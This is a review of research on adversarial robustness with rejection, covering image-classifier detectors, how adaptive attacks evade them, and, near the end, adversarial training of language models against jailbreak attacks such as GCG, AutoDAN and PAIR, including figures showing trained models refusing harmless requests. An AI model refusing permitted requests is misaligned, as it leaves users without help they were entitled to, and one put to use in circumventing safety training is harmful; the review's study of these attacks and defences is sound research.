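Chen, Raghuram and colleagues later tested confidence-calibrated training with a stronger set of attacks, adapted to each defence (*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, 2023). Their score was the share of images for which the classifier labelled the unaltered version correctly and no allowed perturbation made it accept a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the new attacks cut calibrated training's score from 43.7% to 27.7% at a budget of 8/255, and from 38.2% to 8.8% at 16/255.

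The table compares its scores under the new attacks with those of ordinary adversarial training plus a confidence threshold. All thresholds rejected about 1% of correctly classified unaltered images on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary, with threshold | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.0% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 46.1% | 45.3% |
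| SVHN, 16/255 | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10.5% | 8.8% |

Calibrated training kept its advantage at the larger budget only on MNIST. Its lead over ordinary training on SVHN had come from attacks that were too weak. This may be because calibrated training makes confidence flat near the edge of the perturbation ball, which gives a gradient attack little direction. Chen and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks, so the large gains against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks still rest on the earlier attacks and deserve some doubt.

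Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier given calibrated training rejects inputs with very small perturbations. For 99.3% of MNIST test digits, it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a fifteenth of the training budget. This is unsurprising, because the target confidence falls steeply as the perturbation grows. On SVHN, the target is 0.32 after a change of one level, well below the threshold of 0.6. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can therefore do so easily, and many ways of scoring rejections ignore this.

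### CARL: rejection is free only under attack

Some training methods put an explicit cost on rejection. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, treat rejecting an unaltered image as an ordinary error but put no cost on rejecting a perturbed one. Their objective is

natural error + λ · adversarial error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of images for which some allowed perturbation makes the classifier accept a wrong label. The weight λ is fixed, and a larger value makes the classifier more cautious.

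Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning or CARL, gives the network an extra "abstain" class, much like NULL. These error rates change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the trainer minimises a smooth substitute. For unaltered images it is the usual cross-entropy. For perturbed images, one version uses the product

(−log p_y) · (−log p_a)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_a that of abstaining. The product is small if either probability is close to one. If p_y is 0.05 and p_a is 0.90, it is about 0.32, while the cross-entropy for the correct class alone would be 3.0. NULL labelling sets how much probability should move to the extra class for each size of perturbation, while CARL leaves the network to choose between the correct label and abstaining.

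Many detectors of adversarial examples had failed against attackers who accounted for them, so Laidlaw and Feizi adapted their attacks to avoid both the abstain class and the correct one. Directly maximising the training loss led to gradient masking. A network trained against one adapted attack tended to be weak against another, so they picked an attack at random during training.

They compared CARL with a simple rule that needs no new training. An adversarially trained classifier rejects any input within a distance γ of its decision boundary, using PGD to check whether the boundary is that close. To succeed, an attacker must push the input γ past the boundary, which uses up part of the budget. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first three columns of figures are for unaltered images, and the last gives the adversarial error.

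| Method | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Distance rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Distance rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

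Both methods can make successful attacks rare, but each had to reject nearly half of the unaltered images to bring the adversarial error down to about 12%. At a similar adversarial error, CARL correctly labelled at most about three percentage points more of the unaltered images than the other method. Its advantage was larger on MNIST, where it more than halved the adversarial error at the same natural error.

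On CIFAR-10, CARL is much faster than the distance rule because it doesn't need to run an attack to classify an image. It also mislabels far fewer ordinary images, because it rejects most of those it would have got wrong. CARL's lead may be larger than this comparison shows, since Laidlaw and Feizi tested CARL with six attacks and the distance rule only with PGD.

### ATRO: every rejection costs the same

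*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier f and a rejection function r together, and rejects an input x when r(x) is zero or less. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c, whether or not the input is perturbed. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, and training minimises that loss.

Kato and colleagues developed the method for two classes and required c to be between 0 and 1/2. If c were zero, the classifier could avoid any penalty by rejecting everything. If c were 1/2 or more, rejecting would be no better than guessing at random. Their neural-network tests used c = 0.3, which makes rejecting an input better than labeling it when the chance of a wrong label is above 30%.

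In one test, the network was trained to distinguish aeroplanes from everything else in CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The comparison network also had a rejection function but no adversarial training.

| Attack | Error, comparison | Rejected, comparison | Error, ATRO | Rejected, ATRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 26.7% | 4.2% | 11.3% | 2.6% |
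| PGD, 8/255 | 32.7% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

ATRO halved the errors under attack, but rejection can't be the main reason, because ATRO rejected fewer attacked images than the comparison network. The gain probably came from adversarial training. Kato and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained neural network without a rejection function, which would have separated the two effects.

ATRO's error rates are also less impressive than they look. Aeroplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the test kept that proportion, a classifier that always answered "not an aeroplane" would have an error rate of 10% under any attack, which is lower than ATRO's at either budget.

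### Rectified rejection: predicting the probability of the true label

CARL and ATRO learn when to reject an input by balancing rejections against errors. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead train a network to estimate how far its own answer can be trusted. Their training loss does not penalize rejection. After training, they set the rejection threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 5% of the inputs it labels correctly.

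Ordinary confidence is the probability a network assigns to the label it chooses. Pang and colleagues define true confidence as the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the network chooses a label with a probability of 0.7, its true confidence is 0.7 when that label is correct and at most 0.3 when it is wrong. Whenever ordinary confidence is above one half, a threshold of one half on true confidence therefore separates all right answers from wrong ones.

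True confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to the correct label, would be a much better guide to rejection than ordinary confidence, but computing it requires the correct label, which the classifier doesn't have. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 53.6% without rejection. Rejecting inputs by ordinary confidence raised accuracy on the accepted ones to 57.2%, while rejecting them by true confidence raised it to 88.8%.

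Pang and colleagues therefore add a small second output, A(x), between 0 and 1, and estimate true confidence as

rectified confidence = ordinary confidence × A(x)

Training fits this product to the true confidence on perturbed training images, whose labels are known. Ideally, A(x) is 1 when the network is right. If the network gives a wrong class 0.7 and the correct class 0.2, the ideal A(x) is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the rectified confidence to 0.2.

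Pang and colleagues prove that rectified confidence also separates right from wrong answers if A(x) is accurate enough and ordinary confidence is high enough. For example, if the error in A(x) is at most 0.05, ordinary confidence has to exceed about 0.53. But an operator can't check the error on a new input without its label, and only about half of the adversarial inputs in their tests met the conditions.

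The table gives accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images for the paper's method and for others retrained for the paper. TRADES, the training method that balances clean and robust accuracy, appears with both ordinary and rectified confidence. The multi-target attack aims at each wrong class in turn.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Multi-target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | 85.5% | 51.7% | 30.4% | 46.2% |
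| ATRO | 73.4% | 36.0% | 21.4% | 32.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 34.2% |
| TRADES, ordinary confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.5% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 54.8% |

Rectifying the confidence improved TRADES by about one percentage point, a tiny fraction of the gain that true confidence could offer. A simple confidence threshold on TRADES also beat CARL and ATRO in every column, so training the classifier and rejector jointly showed no benefit here. Pang and colleagues ran and tuned the competing methods themselves, so these comparisons call for some caution. Confidence-calibrated training again looked much worse under a different attack. Its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 51.7% under PGD to 34.2% under the multi-target attack.

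All the attacks in the table targeted only the classifier. Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks on the classifier and the rejector together, and rectified confidence still did better than the baselines. They also report 84.3% accuracy on accepted images under AutoAttack, compared with 48.6% without rejection. This figure is easy to misread because their version of AutoAttack returned the unaltered image whenever the attack failed, and AutoAttack doesn't target the rejector.

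### An "adversarial" class for network traffic

The extra class has recently reappeared in network security. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic as normal or as part of an attack. A hacker wants malicious traffic to pass as normal. Alatawi perturbed malicious records with eight attack methods, using one neural network as the surrogate, and gave the results to 15 detectors, including the surrogate.

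Alatawi then retrained the detectors with a third class, "adversarial", for the perturbed records. An evasion succeeds only if the detector labels the record normal, so both "attack" and "adversarial" count as successful defences. The evasions' average success rate fell from 56% to 25%.

The study doesn't explain how it computed these averages, but the first is consistent with its other figures. The test data contained 230,879 unperturbed malicious records and 205,224 perturbed ones. On average, the original detectors recognised 87% of the unperturbed records and 67% of the two groups combined. This implies that they missed about 55% of the perturbed records, which matches the reported 56% after allowing for rounding. Both detection averages weight all 15 detectors equally and include the surrogate, on which the attacks were effectively white-box. By the same calculation, the surrogate missed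 about 82% of the perturbed records. Excluding it would lower the average miss rate only to about 54%.

Two other figures in the study are wrong or inconsistent. The abstract gives the original success rate as 41% instead of 56%. The text describes the fall from 56% to 25% as a reduction of 44.46%, but the rate fell by about 55%, and roughly 45% of it remained.

Success rates also differed widely between attacks. After retraining, FGSM succeeded 3% of the time and PGD 5%, but one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 39% of the time. ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries to the surrogate, succeeded 44% of the time. That version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 9% of the time against ensembles of the original detectors, which had no adversarial training. An ensemble of retrained decision-tree models did best, with attacks succeeding 3% of the time on average. It stopped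 every attack except ZOO, which succeeded 27% of the time.

These results probably overstate the protection, because Alatawi trained and tested the detectors on the same eight attacks, computed on the same surrogate. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight had produced a perturbed record, so the attacks leave distinctive traces. The detectors may have learned those traces, as the deepfake detectors trained on PGD examples apparently did. Nobody attacked the retrained detectors directly or tested them on an attack they had not been trained on.

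The study also can't show whether the extra class helps, because it has no second set of detectors trained on the same perturbed records with the label "attack". Classifying a perturbed record as "attack" would block an evasion just as well as assigning it to the extra class.

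## Is rejecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them?

Attacks on detectors and a theorem about them both suggest that rejecting adversarial examples is only a little easier than classifying them. A detector tries to recognise altered inputs so that the system can reject them. Many researchers have built detectors because a system that can reject an altered image has two acceptable responses, the correct label or no label, while an ordinary classifier must give the correct label.

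### Ten detectors under attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers. For each image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced a chosen wrong label.

Some detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for adversarial inputs, much like NULL labelling, and Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. On MNIST, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the attacks, respectively. On CIFAR-10, they also rejected 40% of the unaltered images when catching 70% of the attacks. Another detector, which uses the classifier's internal signals, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. It caught only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's examples, while rejecting 28% of unaltered images.

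An attacker who knew how a detector worked could evade it, and this was true of each of the ten detectors. The table gives the average ℓ2 change the attack needed with and without some of them. The density detector rejects images whose internal features are rare among the training images. The dropout detector runs the network several times with random parts switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary.

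| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Internal signals | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The density and dropout detectors forced attackers to change MNIST images enough that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the density detector did not work at all. The dropout detector made the necessary change about five times as large there, but people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector left 60% of the examples detected. If they had stopped there, the detector would have seemed a fairly good defence, but they reached a 98% success rate by using a different loss function.

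They also tested an attacker who knew the type of defence but not its weights. This attacker trained a copy of the extra-class network on different MNIST images and attacked the copy. The resulting examples fooled the original network 98% of the time, as often as without the defence, and the changes were only 4% larger. Hosseini and colleagues did not test NULL labelling against a matched surrogate of this kind.

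The pattern has continued since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and informed attackers break them, as happened to all 13 defences in a 2020 review.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. The paper treats a classifier and its detector as one system. The system is robust with rejection at an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every input within distance ε of x.

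His theorem concerns any system that meets this condition on some share of images. From it, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2 on at least the same share. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
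3. If no such input exists, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust with rejection at x within 8/255, and an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within 8/255 of x. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches within 4/255 of x̂ for an input that the system accepts. At least one exists, because x is in that range and the system accepts it.

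The search may return a different accepted input, x′. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

The original system gives no wrong labels within 8/255 of x, so the label of x′ is correct. For example, the attacker might change a single colour value from 120 to 124. The search then covers values from 120 to 128, all within eight levels of the original.

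Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr also proved the reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a system that rejects any input with a differently labelled point within ε/2. An attacker who moves an image x by up to ε cannot make this system accept the result with a wrong label. If the system did accept it, the point halfway between the two images, which is within ε/2 of both, would need to have both the wrong label, because the system accepted the altered image, and the correct label, because the classifier is robust around x.

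This second construction lowers clean accuracy because the system also rejects unaltered images that are close to a decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule with γ = 4/255 approximates this construction for a budget of 8/255, and it rejected 30% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### What the theorem does and does not rule out

The theorem doesn't turn a good detector into a usable classifier, because the search in step 2 is too slow. A CIFAR-10 image can have up to 9³⁰⁷² altered versions within 4/255, and finding one the detector accepts is an optimisation problem with no efficient general method. A gradient search might find one quickly, but it could also get stuck among rejected inputs.

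Tramèr's result also doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. There might be slow classifiers far more robust than any that researchers have built, and a good detector could be the first step towards one. Tramèr doubts this because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation. The slow classifier built from a detector needs no training data beyond the detector's, and it uses its extra computation only when labelling an input.

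The theorem does rule out a large gap between the two tasks in the amount of data they need. Limits on accuracy that apply to every classifier, however slow, also apply to systems with rejection at twice the budget. (Tramèr's paper gives this as half the budget, but the theorem implies double.) In the problem Tsipras and colleagues devised, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06. A system with rejection and the same clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy at 0.12.

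The proof works only for distance measures that obey the triangle inequality. All the usual norms obey it, but the size of an adversarial patch, measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not.

### A plausibility check for published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing each one's claimed robust accuracy with that of a leading adversarially trained classifier at half the perturbation budget. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted these from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector wrongly rejected up to 20% of unaltered images, missed up to 19% of attacks and had a 5% error rate on unaltered images, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%.

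Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best known. The table gives some of the claims.

| Dataset | Detector's budget | Detector's claim | Classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
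| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, which probably explains the implausible claims. Carlini and Wagner had already broken several of these detectors. Some of the gaps, such as 7% against 5%, are too small to be convincing. The larger gaps may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison classifiers were probably trained against smaller perturbations than those in the test.

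Results backed by mathematical proofs of robustness show no such suspicious gaps. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified system with rejection had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the system with rejection had 32% at 16/255. With these methods, the option to reject allowed perturbations about twice as large at similar proven accuracy, as the theorem suggests.

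### Charging for rejections

Tramèr's definition of robustness does not penalize rejecting an altered input, however small the change. A system that rejects every slightly altered image can therefore score perfectly and still be useless, because ordinary photographs also vary slightly. If a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign with a few specks of dirt on it, a person may have to take over.

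Chen and colleagues therefore charge for rejections according to the size of the perturbation. For each image, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ within the budget ε that costs the classifier most:

- An accepted wrong label costs 1.
- A rejection costs c(‖δ‖), which never rises as the perturbation grows.
- A correct label costs nothing.

The average over all images is the total robust loss. Chen and colleagues use two versions of the charge. The step version charges 1 for rejecting any perturbation up to a fraction α₀ of the budget and nothing beyond that. The ramp version falls gradually:

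c(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and t = 2, the penalty for rejecting an image is 0.77 after a change of one level, 0.25 after four levels and zero after eight.

The right penalty for rejecting a perturbed image depends on the application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each fraction α, the curve gives the share of images on which the classifier correctly labels every perturbation of size up to αε and either rejects or correctly labels the larger ones, up to ε. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy. The curve determines the total robust loss for any penalty that falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation size grows from 0 to ε.

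### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a version of Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule, which uses PGD to reject inputs close to a decision boundary. They chose a radius of only 1.4 levels out of 255, so that the system rejected about 5% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

Suppose an image is six levels from the nearest decision boundary, the attacker can change it by up to eight levels, and the system rejects anything within two levels of the boundary. A change of less than four levels leaves the image more than two levels from the boundary, so the system accepts it with the correct label. A change of eight levels can push the image across the boundary, where a classifier without rejection would mislabel it, but it can go at most two levels past, so this system rejects it.

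The table gives the total robust loss at the perturbation budgets used in training, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In the "free" columns, rejecting an image adds to the loss only if the image is unaltered. The step columns use α₀ = 0.05 and the ramp columns use t = 2.

| Method | MNIST, free | MNIST, step | MNIST, ramp | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-10, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
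| PGD training, threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| TRADES, threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| PGD training, CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

CPR had the lowest loss in every column except the MNIST ramp, where its loss was higher because it tends to reject large perturbations that the other methods label correctly. It also did better against perturbations larger than the training budget. On MNIST at 0.4, every method with an adversarially trained classifier and a confidence threshold had a loss of 1.000, while CPR's loss was about 0.1 with PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, however, CPR's best loss was still 0.78.

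Confidence-calibrated training does very badly once rejecting slightly perturbed inputs is penalized, because its confidence falls steeply as perturbations grow. The CIFAR-10 step column slightly overstates this weakness, because with α₀ = 0.05 the full penalty applies only to changes of up to 0.4 pixel levels, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

CPR's CIFAR-10 results also pass Tramèr's check. Its loss of 0.429 with free rejection means a robust accuracy of 57% at 8/255, well below the 79% that his comparison classifier reached at 4/255. Like the distance rule, CPR is slow, because it takes ten PGD steps to classify each CIFAR-10 image.

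### The price of abstaining

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that when a two-class classifier abstains more often, its nominal error always rises. This error counts rejections of unaltered inputs as mistakes, while their adversarial error counts only accepted wrong labels. Both are much the same as the errors CARL uses.

Enlarging the region of rejected inputs without moving the decision boundary raises the nominal error if the added region contains unaltered inputs that were previously labeled correctly, and lowers the adversarial error if it contains perturbed inputs that were previously mislabeled. Four classifiers on MNIST followed this pattern as the researchers raised the confidence threshold.

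The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it is narrower than the paper's conclusion that robustness can improve only if ordinary performance gets worse. It compares larger and smaller rejection regions for one fixed classifier, but a better-trained classifier could reduce both errors at once.

The location of the rejection region also matters. For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues derived a condition for the best region around the decision boundaries. At every edge of the region, a slight extension must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, one could improve the classifier by extending one edge and pulling back another.

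### Choosing a loss that trains the right behaviour

As with CARL, training needs a smooth substitute for the true loss, which penalises errors and rejections. A substitute is calibrated if minimising it at each input also minimises the true loss. In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) studied calibration for linear classifiers with two classes, ℓ2 perturbations and a fixed rejection penalty d below one half. They report a proof that no differentiable convex loss based on the classifier's margin is calibrated, although such losses are popular because they are easy to minimise. They suggest two non-convex losses instead, without proving that either is calibrated.

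The proof is doubtful because it requires the classifier to choose a label as soon as that label's probability exceeds one half. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.2 and the likelier label has a probability of 0.6, answering incurs an average penalty of at least 0.4. The best classifier would reject, so a calibrated loss should not make the classifier answer.

The experiments offer little support either. They used only artificial points on a plane, with two equally common classes. In the tests of one proposed loss, no classifier correctly labelled more than 51% of the unaltered points it accepted, which is about as good as guessing. In one setting with a rejection cost of 0.2, the classifier rejected every point. Its average cost was 0.2, the lowest in the results for that loss, so a useless classifier can get the best score even when every rejection is penalised.

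### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Higher robust accuracy does not guarantee better rejection. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that reject the inputs they are least certain about. Their main score is the share of inputs that the network accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all rejection thresholds. One recent method, IKL-AT, had a higher average of clean and robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training (69.9% versus 68.1%) but a slightly worse rejection score (8.00 versus 7.85).

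Under AutoAttack at 8/255, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of inputs while keeping the risk of error at 5%. These figures may be too favourable, because AutoAttack is designed only to make the label wrong. An attacker who also tried to raise the network's confidence in the wrong label could get more errors past the threshold.

Sournac and colleagues propose training the network to output how much evidence it has for each class. Every class starts with one unit, and its probability is its share of the total. With ten classes, each has a probability of 0.1 before any evidence is added, and 90 units of evidence for one class give it 91 of 100 units, or a probability of 0.91. Training penalises differences between the logarithms of these amounts for the original and perturbed images. Compared with the best earlier method, their method raised the average of clean and robust accuracy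 from 70.3% to 71.8% and improved the rejection score from 7.68 to 6.52.

Separate detectors still do poorly against attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduced a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under a white-box attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector alone gave a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% when it rejected 5% of unaltered images.

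In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (*Learning to Verify*) directly attacked four older kinds of detector on three datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Between 97% and 100% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. One of the four was a simplified version of the detector whose claimed 81% at 20/255 had failed Tramèr's check.

Their own detector did better. It uses a second network, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The researchers attack both networks together during training and teach the verifier to give the original label. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. When it rejected about 5% of unaltered images, it caught 43% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 49% on STL-10, another collection of photographs. When it rejected 1% of unaltered images,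 as Carlini and Wagner recommend, it caught only 22% to 29% of the examples.

The protection did not carry over well to ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3, six times the budget RobustBench uses. About 95% of the adversarial examples got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 38% did on STL-10.

Nearly all the gain came from adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 test, 99.8% of the ℓ∞ examples got past the verifier without adversarial training, and 53.8% did with it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also added "activation signatures", which make training examples resemble the target class inside the network. These improved the verifier's clean accuracy but let more attacks through. The verifier is therefore close to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier whose answer the system uses as a check.

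## Does the same training protect language models and models that read images?

Adversarial training makes language models much harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but it often makes them also refuse harmless ones. In models that read images, it protects well against small changes to the pixels, and the latest version of the training reduces ordinary performance only slightly.

### A norm ball for words

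A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can't change a token like "garden" slightly, the way they can change a pixel's colour value from 120 to 121. But the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a trainer can shift those numbers by any amount. In Mistral-7B, a small open model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token request has 81,920, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

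Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put a separate ℓ2 ball around each embedding. For a request with tokens v₁, …, vₙ and embeddings E(v₁), …, E(vₙ), the training attack may use any input of the form

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

For Mistral-7B, ε, the radius of the ball around each token's embedding, was 5% of the average size of an embedding. Most points in these balls match no token, so nobody could type them. Real attackers add text or rewrite the whole request, which moves the input outside the balls. Only experiments can show whether training inside the balls protects against attacks written in real text.

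The attacker's goal is also different. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. The attack used in training therefore looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply most likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Write x for a harmful request, ŷ for a harmful reply and y for a safe one, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that." An ordinary request x_u has a useful answer y_u. CAT adapts the min-max method to the loss

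E[ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ] − E[ log p(y_u | x_u) ]

The first average falls when the harmful reply becomes less likely and the safe one more likely, with δ chosen by a ten-step gradient attack. The second rewards useful answers to ordinary requests, and the training data contained seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. Without this term, a model could do well by refusing everything, much as Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks gave the same digit for every image. The researchers also limited how far training could push the first two terms, because pushing them too far made models stop answering harmless requests.

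A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests for training. It trains the model to increase the likelihood of the safe reply relative to the harmful one by a fixed factor over the original model. This factor is about 7.4 with the setting used for two of the models. The loss also rises if the increase is larger than that, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

The main advantage of both methods is that they need less computation. An earlier method, R2D2, trains on real text produced by GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of tokens to the request. One GCG attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, while a CAT attack takes 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 708 times as many passes as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO, which is the paper's headline figure. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced a later method of this kind, estimates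 that training a model with seven billion weights costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests, using attacks that produce real text. AutoDAN and PAIR rewrite the request automatically. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless, answered |
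|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Protection carried over from embeddings to text, but unevenly. CAT cut GCG's success rate sharply on all three models but hardly helped Mistral-7B against PAIR. R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack used in its training, but still failed against PAIR 60% of the time. The protection came from the perturbations. When the researchers trained two models the same way as CAPO but without an attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40.

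### Why would it work on real text?

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so this is weak evidence that robustness to one attack predicts robustness to the other.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified, linear version of a language model that reads N worked examples and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker changes M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size ε, the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

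(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding step stretches the input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger ε makes the bound smaller, which Fu and Wang take as a clear explanation of why CAT works.

The theorem does not guarantee that a larger ε lowers the true error. The σᵢ come from the trained model, so a larger ε may change them too, and the upper bound is certain to fall only if they stay the same. Even if the bound falls, the true error may not.

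Fu and Wang used the theory to design a variant, ER-CAT, which penalises differences among the σᵢ. It gave better answers than CAT on two of six models, but attacks on those two were somewhat more successful. Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight should preserve usefulness by itself, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty helped.

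### Needless refusals

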